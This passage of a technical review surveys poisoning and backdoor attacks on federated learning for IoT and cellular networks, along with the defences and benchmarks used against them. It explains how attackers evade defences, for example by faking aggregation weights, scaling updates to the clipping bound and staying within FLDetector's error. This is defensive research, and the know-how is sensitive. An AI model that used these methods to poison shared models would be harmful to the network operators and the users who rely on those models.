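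The table shows the options for 20 devices, 2 of them malicious.

| Groups | Devices in each | Averages the attackers can spoil | Time slots | Does the median hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 of 20 | 20 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 2 of 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 2 of 4 | 4 | Not if the attackers are in different groups |
| 1 | 20 | 1 of 1 | 1 | No |

With four groups, the averages for one parameter might be 0.1 in the two honest groups and 5 in the two that contain an attacker. Every value from 0.1 to 5 has the same total distance to these four averages, so the median does not favor the honest pair. Two attackers land in different groups in 79% of rounds, so this would happen most of the time.

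Larger groups save more radio time but tolerate fewer attackers. Groups of m devices cut the number of slots by a factor of m, but they guarantee protection only if the attackers' share of devices is below 1/(2m). That limit is 25% for pairs, 10% for groups of five, and 1% for groups of 50. If attackers control only 0.1% of a large fleet, an operator could keep most of the savings in radio time.

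In the earlier *Robust Federated Learning via Over-The-Air Computation* (2021), Sifaou and Li tested 100 devices in 20 groups. Nine devices, the most the guarantee covers, were malicious and sent random noise. The model learned to recognise digits with the grouped method but not with plain over-the-air averaging.

Non-IID data reduced accuracy more than the attacks did. In the 2022 paper, a small neural network reached 95.3% accuracy on IID digits and 65.6% on non-IID digits, with no attackers. Sifaou and Li then replaced each group average with the mean of three randomly chosen ones before taking the median, a step similar to bucketing. This raised non-IID accuracy to 93.8%, but it cut the number of attackers the method is guaranteed to tolerate to a third, or 3 for 20 groups. With five attackers, accuracy was 95.5%, higher than with none, so the attack in that test can't have been demanding.

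### A median computed over the air

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* needs no groups because it finds a geometric median by repeated weighted averaging, which uses only sums. In each repetition, the server broadcasts its current guess, and each device weights its own model by the inverse of the model's distance from that guess. All devices transmit their weighted models and weights at once, and the server divides the sum of the weighted models by the sum of the weights to get the next guess.

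In simulations with 50 devices and handwritten digits, the method's results were close to those without radio noise, though the gap grew with the number of attackers. The method may not save radio time, because the simulation allowed up to 1,000 repetitions per round, whereas 50 devices with separate time slots would need only 50 transmissions.

A more serious weakness is that each device calculates its own weight. Suppose the guess is 1, two honest devices have models of 0.9 and two have 1.1, and an attacker has 10. The honest devices are each 0.1 from the guess, so each has a weight of 10. The attacker's correct weight is 1/9, which would make the next guess about 1.02. If the attacker instead claims a weight of 10, and has enough power to transmit the larger signal, the next guess is 2.8, the same as the plain average. The honest devices are now farther from the guess, so their weights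 fall, and if the attacker claims 10 again, the following guess is about 8.4. The attackers in the simulation corrupted their data or their models but apparently computed their weights correctly.

### Grouping devices by past behaviour

Changing the groups every round can also reveal which devices are responsible for bad sums. Suppose 2 of 20 devices are malicious, and the server pairs the devices at random each round and can recognise a pair whose sum is bad. An honest device has a malicious partner in 2 rounds out of 19 on average, so after 20 rounds it has been in about two bad pairs, while each malicious device has been in 20.

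FedSAC, the method of Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*, uses this kind of record to choose the groups. A device gains reputation when the server accepts its group's sum and loses reputation when the server rejects it. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It labels the devices with the lowest reputations as malicious and assigns them a weight of zero. An attacker can ignore this weight and transmit anyway.
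2. It puts the suspects in the same group as far as possible, and sorts the other devices by channel quality and weight.
3. It receives one sum from each group and compares its direction with an update computed from a root dataset, as in FLTrust.
4. It discards the sums that differ too much and adds the rest to the model.

Suspected attackers corrupt fewer groups when they are placed together. Yao and colleagues simulated 40 devices that each held data from a single class, and 6 of the devices were malicious. On small colour photographs, FedSAC was 5.9 to 7.1 percentage points more accurate than random grouping under three untargeted attacks, and it reached the same accuracy in at most 46% as many rounds. On images of digits, it was about 4.5 points more accurate when attackers reversed their updates, and the gain was smaller for the other two attacks.

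FedSAC worked best with two groups, while random grouping needed five. With two groups of 20 devices, one group is free of attackers if all six attackers are in the other, but up to 14 honest devices grouped with them then contribute nothing that round. FedSAC includes a fairness rule to prevent the same devices from losing out every time.

The server also has to know how many devices are malicious, and it can identify them only if it rejects attackers' groups more often than those of honest devices. Yao and colleagues argue that a device which behaves too well to be rejected should no longer count as Byzantine. That is reasonable for untargeted attacks, but a backdoor can do harm even when the device that sent it appears to behave well.

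### Backdoors hidden in the sum

The evidence on backdoors supports this. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems*, tested FedSAC and other defences on non-IID photographs with 20 devices, 6 of them malicious. They used their own versions of the older methods, including a version of best effort voting that relied on weights instead of full power. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. A model without a backdoor would score about 10%.

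| Defence | Scaled update of limited length | Update close to honest ones | Update in an honest direction | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 76.6 |
| FedSAC | 96.9 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Weighted version of best effort voting | 89.5 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 31.9 |
| Trust-Then-Inspect | 10.9 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 11.2 |

FedSAC made almost no difference. Trust-Then-Inspect, Ma and colleagues' defence, removed the backdoors by giving up over-the-air aggregation for some devices. Each device reports a few statistics about its update, including its length, its direction and how much of the change is concentrated in a few parameters. The server ranks the devices by these statistics. The top half transmit over the air, the next 30% upload their updates individually for layer-by-layer inspection, and the server excludes the rest.

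With 20 devices, the defence takes seven transmissions instead of one. Each round took 20.9 seconds, compared with 17.1 for FedSAC. The defence also cut attack success rates from 70–100% to 10–13% on a task closer to IoT, recognising types of radio signal.

The result depends on devices reporting their statistics truthfully. Ma and colleagues assume a trusted reporting interface, so an attacker can adjust an update to improve its statistics but cannot invent them. Without attestation or a similar safeguard, a malicious device could report ideal figures, join the best half and avoid inspection. The method also tunes the importance of each statistic in advance on simulated attacks, so it may do worse against other kinds of attack.

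### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation hides updates with cryptography, so clients don't need to transmit simultaneously. Isaksson and Norrman (2020), in *Secure Federated Learning in 5G Mobile Networks*, designed a version for the 5G core in which the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) is the server and other network functions, such as those at base stations, are the clients. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret key and uses it to generate a random mask as long as the update. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

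Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 2, 5 and 3. In each calculation, they keep only the remainder after dividing by 100, so a masked value could be any number from 0 to 99 and reveals nothing by itself. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 75, and B and C share 60.

| Client | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 40 + 75 = 117 | 17 |
| B | 5 − 40 + 60 = 25 | 25 |
| C | 3 − 75 − 60 = −132 | 68 |

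The values sent add up to 110, which leaves 10 after division by 100. This is the correct sum of 2, 5 and 3.

If C loses its connection before sending, its masks do not cancel, and the server gets 17 + 25 = 42 instead of the correct sum of 7. Practical systems therefore let the remaining clients help the server remove the missing client's masks. This matters for IoT devices, which often drop out. The number of keys can also be a burden, because 100 clients form 4,950 pairs, although clients can reuse their keys to generate fresh masks in later rounds.

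The masks hide a malicious client's update as well as an honest one's. If C sends an update of 50 instead of 3, the server sees another random-looking number and a sum of 57. Isaksson and Norrman also hide how many training examples each client used, because the number could reveal something about the client's data. The server sees only the total, so it is harder to notice an attacker who exaggerates its number of examples to give its update more weight.

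Grouping can help here too, since the server could run secure aggregation separately in each group and take a median of the results. The drawback is weaker privacy instead of more radio time. In a group of two, for example, the server sees each client's update added to only one other.

### Proofs about a hidden update

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as a complement to secure aggregation. Such a proof convinces the server that a hidden value meets some condition without revealing the value. To show that its update is within bounds, a client typically does three things:

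1. It publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the values in the update but does not reveal them.
2. It proves that the masked update it sent contains the same values.
3. It proves that every value lies in the allowed range and that the length of the whole update is below the limit.

A client can prove that a hidden whole number lies between 0 and 255 by committing to eight binary digits, proving that each is 0 or 1, and proving that together they form the number. The server rejects a client whose proof fails. An honest client whose update is too long can shorten it before sending, which gives the same result as norm clipping.

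EIFFeL and RoFL are well-known systems of this kind. EIFFeL can enforce almost any condition on the updates, but the clients check one another's updates, so going from 10 to 100 clients multiplies each client's work by about 100. RoFL checks only the size of the values and the length of the update, and its overhead grows slowly with the number of clients. However, it has to abandon the sum if it detects cheating, so one malicious device could block training repeatedly. ACORN-robust can remove the cheating clients and continue, but it needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages to add up the updates of 1,000 clients.

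*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reduces the number of exchanges to three, regardless of the number of clients. A small committee of clients helps the server decrypt the sum, and the server excludes clients with invalid proofs. Each client does about 1.6 times as much computation as in ACORN-robust, but computing a sum can be up to 8.9 times faster because the server spends less time waiting for replies. The experiments assumed that at most 5% of clients drop out and at most 5% are malicious, but dropout could easily exceed 5% in a fleet of sleeping sensors.

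These systems were designed for clients such as phones and laptops, and a small sensor would be slow to compute the proofs. Suppose its processor takes 10 milliseconds for one multiplication on an elliptic curve, the basic operation in many of these systems. At one multiplication per parameter, a proof for the IoT traffic model of Nguyen and colleagues, which has about 507,000 parameters, would take 85 minutes per round. Range proofs usually need more than one multiplication per parameter. With 5,000 parameters, the same calculation gives 50 seconds, which may be acceptable once a day. If the sensor is too slow, a gateway with mains power could train the model and compute the proofs.

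### What a bound leaves open

Armadillo guarantees that malicious clients can affect the sum only by choosing different values within the allowed range, but that may be enough to plant a backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues defeated norm clipping with an update scaled to exactly the bound. Ma, Lee and colleagues found the same weakness when they ranked devices by the length of their updates alone. Attackers who kept their scaled updates within a normal range had a success rate of 90.3%.

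Limiting the change to each parameter as well as the update's total length makes it harder to concentrate a backdoor in a few parameters. If the length limit is 3 and no parameter may change by more than 0.01, an attacker must change at least 90,000 parameters to use the full length. That is only 9% of a model with a million parameters. The server also can't see individual updates, so it can't adjust the limits to the typical length of honest updates as FLAME does.

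Clients can prove more than the size of their updates. With a system as flexible as EIFFeL, they could prove that their updates point in roughly the same direction as one from a root dataset, but the right-angle backdoor that gets past FLTrust could pass this check too. Proving that a client carried out a training step correctly would rule out scaled updates, but it would require much more computation and would not show whether the training data were genuine. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) instead combines verification with a step that separates consistent updates from outliers before aggregation. This step can again exclude honest devices with rare data.

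Trusted hardware at the server could avoid many of these proofs. Clients would use attestation to check that a trusted execution environment runs the agreed program, then encrypt their updates for it. The program could decrypt the updates, apply FLAME or Krum and release only the result, so the operator would never see an individual update. All the updates would have to fit in protected memory, which can still leak secrets. The program would also have the same weaknesses as the defence it runs. Trusted hardware can't recover individual updates from over-the-air aggregation, because the signals have already merged when they reach the antenna.

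## How attacks and defences are tested

FLAME removed every backdoor in its original tests on IoT traffic, yet several later attacks got past it. Many defences have a similar history, because the result of a test depends on the attack, the data and the number of attackers as well as on the defence. A test has to include at least four things before it can justify the claim that a defence works:

- an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it
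- data as varied and difficult as the clients' real data
- a share of malicious clients that someone could plausibly control, with the server selecting clients at random
- measurements of both clean accuracy and attack success

### Six pitfalls

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six common weaknesses in their experiments.

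| Pitfall | How common it was | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | Attacks do little damage whatever the defence |
| IID data | About 50% | Honest updates lie close together, so malicious ones stand out |
| Slow training | About 40% had clients send one gradient per round | The attacker has more rounds in which to do damage |
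| Small groups | Only 24% tested large fleets with client sampling | Storage costs and rarely selected clients go unnoticed |
| Simple attacks | About 40% relied on attacks such as noise or flipped labels | The defence never faces a careful attacker |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% measured accuracy client by client | A good average can hide clients the model fails |

They then retested three defences, mostly with 20% of clients malicious. Under the attack of Fang and colleagues, the first defence, the trimmed mean, lost only one or two points of accuracy on digits, but the loss reached 50% on small colour photographs. Skewed data also made attacks more damaging, though it had little effect on honest training. On pictures of clothing, increasing the skew by changing the Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack and from 80% to 59% under attack.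 A stronger attack brought it down to 51%.

The second defence, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It made no mistakes on digits or clothing, but it missed every malicious client on characters handwritten by 300 people.

Khan and colleagues also designed an attack against FLDetector. Each malicious client computes the server's prediction of its update and adds a harmful change about as large as the usual prediction error. Suppose the server predicts 0.10 and honest clients' updates typically differ from their predictions by 0.03. An attacker who sends 0.07 then looks as consistent as an honest client. At least some malicious clients escaped detection in 30 of the 32 combinations of data, training method and attacker share. In one test on clothing data, FLDetector missed 30% of the malicious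 clients and expelled 62% of the honest ones.

Researchers almost never test backdoor defences against an attacker who knows how the defences work, according to *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review covering machine learning in general. Such tests matter because the adaptive attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* broke all seven of the federated defences tested.

The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after the operator has identified the attackers. It stores every client's past updates and uses them to estimate what honest clients would have sent, which saves most of the retraining. On digits, it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below the level before the attack. On handwritten characters and photographs, accuracy remained 11 and 19 points below the pre-attack level, respectively.

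FedRecover had little advantage over retraining from scratch. In one comparison with equal communication, it reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining with only honest clients reached about 80%. Storing the updates from 100 clients over 1,000 rounds of training on digits took about 200 gigabytes, or about 2 megabytes per update.

A much larger test used text from 342,477 users of a programming forum. In that test, an untargeted attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. This supports the argument that untargeted attacks do little damage when the share of malicious clients is small, although earlier experiments on other data found some damage when 0.01% of clients were malicious.

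Overall accuracy can also mislead when some classes are rare. After the researchers removed 90% of the training pictures from nine of ten classes, overall accuracy was 68%, but average accuracy across classes was only 52%. An intrusion detector trained mostly on ordinary traffic could similarly have high overall accuracy but detect rare attacks poorly.

### A benchmark of poisoning attacks

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents FLPoison, a benchmark that tests many methods under the same conditions. It combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training methods and two levels of data skew, for a total of 2,040 settings. Every client takes part in every round.

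Simple untargeted attacks were surprisingly effective. On photographs, average accuracy across the defences was 71.2% without an attack. Random noise lowered it to 50.3% and reversed updates to 54.2%, while two more carefully designed attacks, *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Max, lowered it only to 70.1% and 65.7%. On digits, the simple and careful attacks did about the same damage.

These averages understate how effective the careful attacks are, because random noise does a lot of damage against weak defences and little against strong ones. An attacker needs to beat only one defence, so the worst result for each defence is more useful than the average.

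Among backdoors tested on photographs, a plain patch had the highest average success rate, at 74.2%. Splitting the patch among clients gave 63.3%, and Neurotoxin gave 25.5%. However, Neurotoxin is designed to make a backdoor last after the attack, which these figures do not measure.

The next table shows how the defences performed, averaged over training methods and levels of skew. The targeted attacks include six backdoors and one label-flipping attack. All figures are percentages.

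| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, digits | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, photographs | Success of targeted attacks, digits | Success of targeted attacks, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
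| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

Bucketing showed none of its reported advantage and did worse than plain averaging in every column. Norm clipping barely reduced the success of targeted attacks. FLTrust was the best defence against untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks on photographs still succeeded nearly half the time, which is consistent with the weakness against backdoors described earlier.

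### A benchmark of backdoors

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on backdoors and makes the attacker's participation more realistic. In its main tests, 10% of clients are malicious and the server selects clients at random. In the tests on photographs, it picks 10 of 100 clients per round. The attack starts after 2,000 honest rounds and lasts for 300. Another 300 honest rounds follow, to measure how long the backdoor survives.

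The table gives the average attack success rate on photographs over the last 30 rounds of the attack, in per cent. The IBA attack trains a neural network to generate its triggers.

| Server's rule | Plain patch | Split patch | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 37.8 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 90.0 | 100 |
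| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 31.9 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 60.5 | 100 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 100 |

The split patch was weaker than the complete one under every rule in the table. It did better when the server selected the attackers together, as in the original experiments. Lian and colleagues traced its apparent advantage in those experiments to the extra malicious updates.

IBA's triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker sent any poisoned updates. Much of IBA's perfect score therefore comes from evasion, which no rule for combining updates is designed to prevent.

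Krum's low figures also depend on how the attackers behave. When all the malicious clients sent scaled updates in the same round, those updates lay close together, so Krum tended to choose one, and the backdoor succeeded 75.8% of the time. Norm clipping stopped that attack completely. Multi-Krum had an unrealistic advantage because the experimenters told the server how many malicious updates each round contained. The paper's text reports that Multi-Krum kept the success rate of a backdoor based on rare pictures below 20%, but its table shows 35.4%.

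Tests need to measure clean accuracy, which is a model's accuracy without an attack, because a defence can block most attacks and still produce a model few operators would want. The clearest example is robust learning rate, which reverses the change to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. On handwritten characters, it kept the success rate of four of the five attacks at or below 0.3%, but its clean accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

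Dao and colleagues found errors in published code. The A3FL code allowed trigger values from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. The corrected attack still worked well on photographs, but on handwritten characters under plain averaging it succeeded 60.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the plain patch. Neurotoxin's experiments had used the same data to train and test the backdoor. The benefit of Neurotoxin and Chameleon also depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset, a factor researchers had largely overlooked.

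### Why one protocol is not enough

The two benchmarks gave different results for FLAME. It was among the better defences against targeted attacks in FLPoison, but in *BackFed* the plain patch succeeded more often under FLAME than under plain averaging. Only about 4% of the updates FLAME discarded in that test were malicious. The papers differ in how many clients take part in each round and how far the server moves the model, among other things, and neither tests which difference explains the different results. A benchmark makes methods comparable under its own conditions, but their ranking may not hold under others.

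Neither benchmark fully meets the first requirement for a convincing test. The attackers in *BackFed* do not know the server's rule. FLPoison includes an attack designed for Krum, but it does not adapt an attack to each of its 17 defences.

A defence that fails against an attack on one dataset can stop the same attack on another. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, found that on photographs the IBA attack succeeded more than 67% of the time against every defence. On traffic signs with IID data, six of the same defences kept its success rate below 10%.

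Random variation can also make results from only a few runs misleading. In *When Does Trust Help?*, a defence appeared to have a large advantage on one set of network traffic after three runs, but the advantage was no longer significant after six. On more skewed data, the attack success rate under another version of the defence rose from 36% to 48% when the number of runs doubled.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrealistic tests often exaggerate the danger of attacks. Suppose the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round. An attacker would need to control about 70 clients to be 99% sure that the server picks at least four of them in a given round. The chance of any particular client being picked five rounds in a row is 1 in 100,000. When the researchers tested attacks under more practical conditions,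 several became unstable or visibly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The deadline for each training round is another difficulty for attackers. In FLPoison, the attack designed for Krum took 97 times as long as normal training. A hijacked sensor running this attack might miss the deadline, although the attacker could avoid this by doing the calculation on a faster computer.

These constraints do not make deployed systems safe. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, 11 of which include no defence against poisoning. An operator who installs one of those 11 without adding a defence would be running plain averaging or something close to it.

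### A simulated fleet of 5,000 devices

In *Large-Scale Federated Learning for IoT Devices*, Atmoko, Setiawan and colleagues ran 150 experiments with 100 to 5,000 simulated devices. The devices were 60% smartphones, 30% sensors and 10% gateways, with different processors, delays and rates of disconnection. The server selected 30% of the available devices in each round, and 10% to 30% of devices were malicious.

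The most useful results concern the differences between devices.

| Device | Participation | Training time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 95.1% | 3.7 seconds | 97.9% |
| Smartphone | 80.6% | 13.0 seconds | 91.7% |
| Sensor | 32.4% | 45.4 seconds | 66.3% |

At these participation rates, the gateways would send about as many updates as the sensors, although there are three times as many sensors. Hijacking a gateway would therefore give an attacker about three times as much influence as hijacking a sensor. Experiments in which every client is equally available do not capture this difference.

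The results on scale are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell from 91.8% with 100 devices to 77.2% with 5,000, and Atmoko and colleagues recommend a limit of about 2,000 devices per federation. But they divided the same datasets among more devices. A dataset of 60,000 training images gives each device an average of 600 in a fleet of 100, but 12 in a fleet of 5,000. This lack of data could explain much of the decline, and a real fleet would collect more data as it grew. The paper also reports that the largest fleet reached the 85% accuracy target in about 78 rounds, although its final accuracy was 77.2%.

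The security figures deserve even less weight. The reported attack success rates are 76.0% under Krum, 77.4% under the trimmed mean and 71.5% under the median. Each rate is the same for all four types of attack, which is very unlikely if the researchers measured the attacks separately. For plain averaging, one table gives 87.9%, but the four figures in another have a mean of 78.2%.

Although the study is about IoT, its data were pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects. It included no sensor readings, moving devices or attackers who adapt to the defence. The smallest share of attackers it tested was 10%, which would mean 500 hijacked devices in the largest fleet.

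### What a defence costs

*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen et al., 2026) measures the energy used by deep partition aggregation. This defence divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned example can affect only one model, so an attacker has to corrupt many parts to change the result.

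With 15 parts, accuracy was around 80%. Poisoning up to 15% of the data caused fewer than 1% of the targeted examples to be misclassified, but poisoning 40% raised this to 28%. With 500 parts, accuracy fell to about 50% and energy use rose by over 200 watt-hours, or more than 10%. The amount of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use, so the defence would use this extra energy even if nobody attacked.

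The experiment gives only a rough idea of how much energy the defence would use in a mobile network, because Losada and colleagues trained an image classifier on desktop computers with all the data in one place. They also published no energy figure for training without the defence, so their comparison shows how much energy a stronger setting adds but not how much the defence itself adds.

For a battery-powered client, communication may matter more than the server's calculations. Each upload of Liu and colleagues' larger model uses 16.5 joules, so a sensor with 20,000 joules available for uploads could send one update a day for a little over three years. A defence that triples the communication, as the geometric median does under secure aggregation, would use up the same energy in about 13 months.

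A filter that runs entirely on the server can also waste a client's battery by discarding honest updates. In *BackFed*, FLAME discarded 39% of them in rounds with no attacker. At that rate, the sensor would use about 27 joules for every update that reached the shared model.

Voting among 15 models would also be difficult for small devices. If each model were 2 megabytes, a device would need to download and store 30 megabytes. A gateway could store the models and run the vote for the sensors, but the sensors would then depend on their connection to it.

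Computing time on the server is hard to compare between papers. FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long as plain averaging in FLPoison, but in *BackFed* it took only 0.58 seconds, compared with 0.35 for plain averaging. Operators would have to time a defence with their own software and number of clients.

### From a simulation to a 6G network

Radio conditions can change the attacker's share of the updates the server receives in a round. Suppose the server selects 90 honest sensors and 10 malicious gateways. At the reliability rates in the 5,000-device study, about 60 honest updates and nearly all 10 malicious ones would arrive, so the attacker's share would rise from 10% to 14%. Real losses would also come in clusters. If a storm or a congested base station cut off a whole district, the server would lose every honest update from that area, and the remaining updates could look very different from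 those of the previous round.

Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has a fixed set of clients, while real devices join and leave unpredictably. FLDetector and reputation scores need a history for each client, and new devices have none. An attacker could also choose when to join, for example just after an operator replaces thousands of old meters and expects unfamiliar updates.

*BackFed* tests a 300-round attack on a fixed set of images. On a real network that trained once a day, the attack would last about ten months, and training may continue for years. Seasons, repairs and new firmware would change honest devices' updates during that time, so a threshold for rejecting updates that suits the fleet in January might exclude many honest devices by July.

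In these benchmarks, the experimenters choose the attack program in advance. A live attacker could also learn from failure, for example by buying a few devices, watching which ones the server bans and trying something else the following week. An operator could test for this by asking specialists to attack a separate copy of the model, trained on real devices. This would also show how well the defence works over real connections.

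Researchers have little public evidence from real attacks to compare with their simulations. Companies already use federated learning in products such as Google's phone keyboard and Apple's Siri. But none of the real poisoning cases NIST cites involved federated learning, and neither the two main benchmarks nor Khan and colleagues cite a documented case of poisoning in a deployed federated system. Such attacks may still have happened, because a backdoor can go unnoticed and a company that found one might not announce it.
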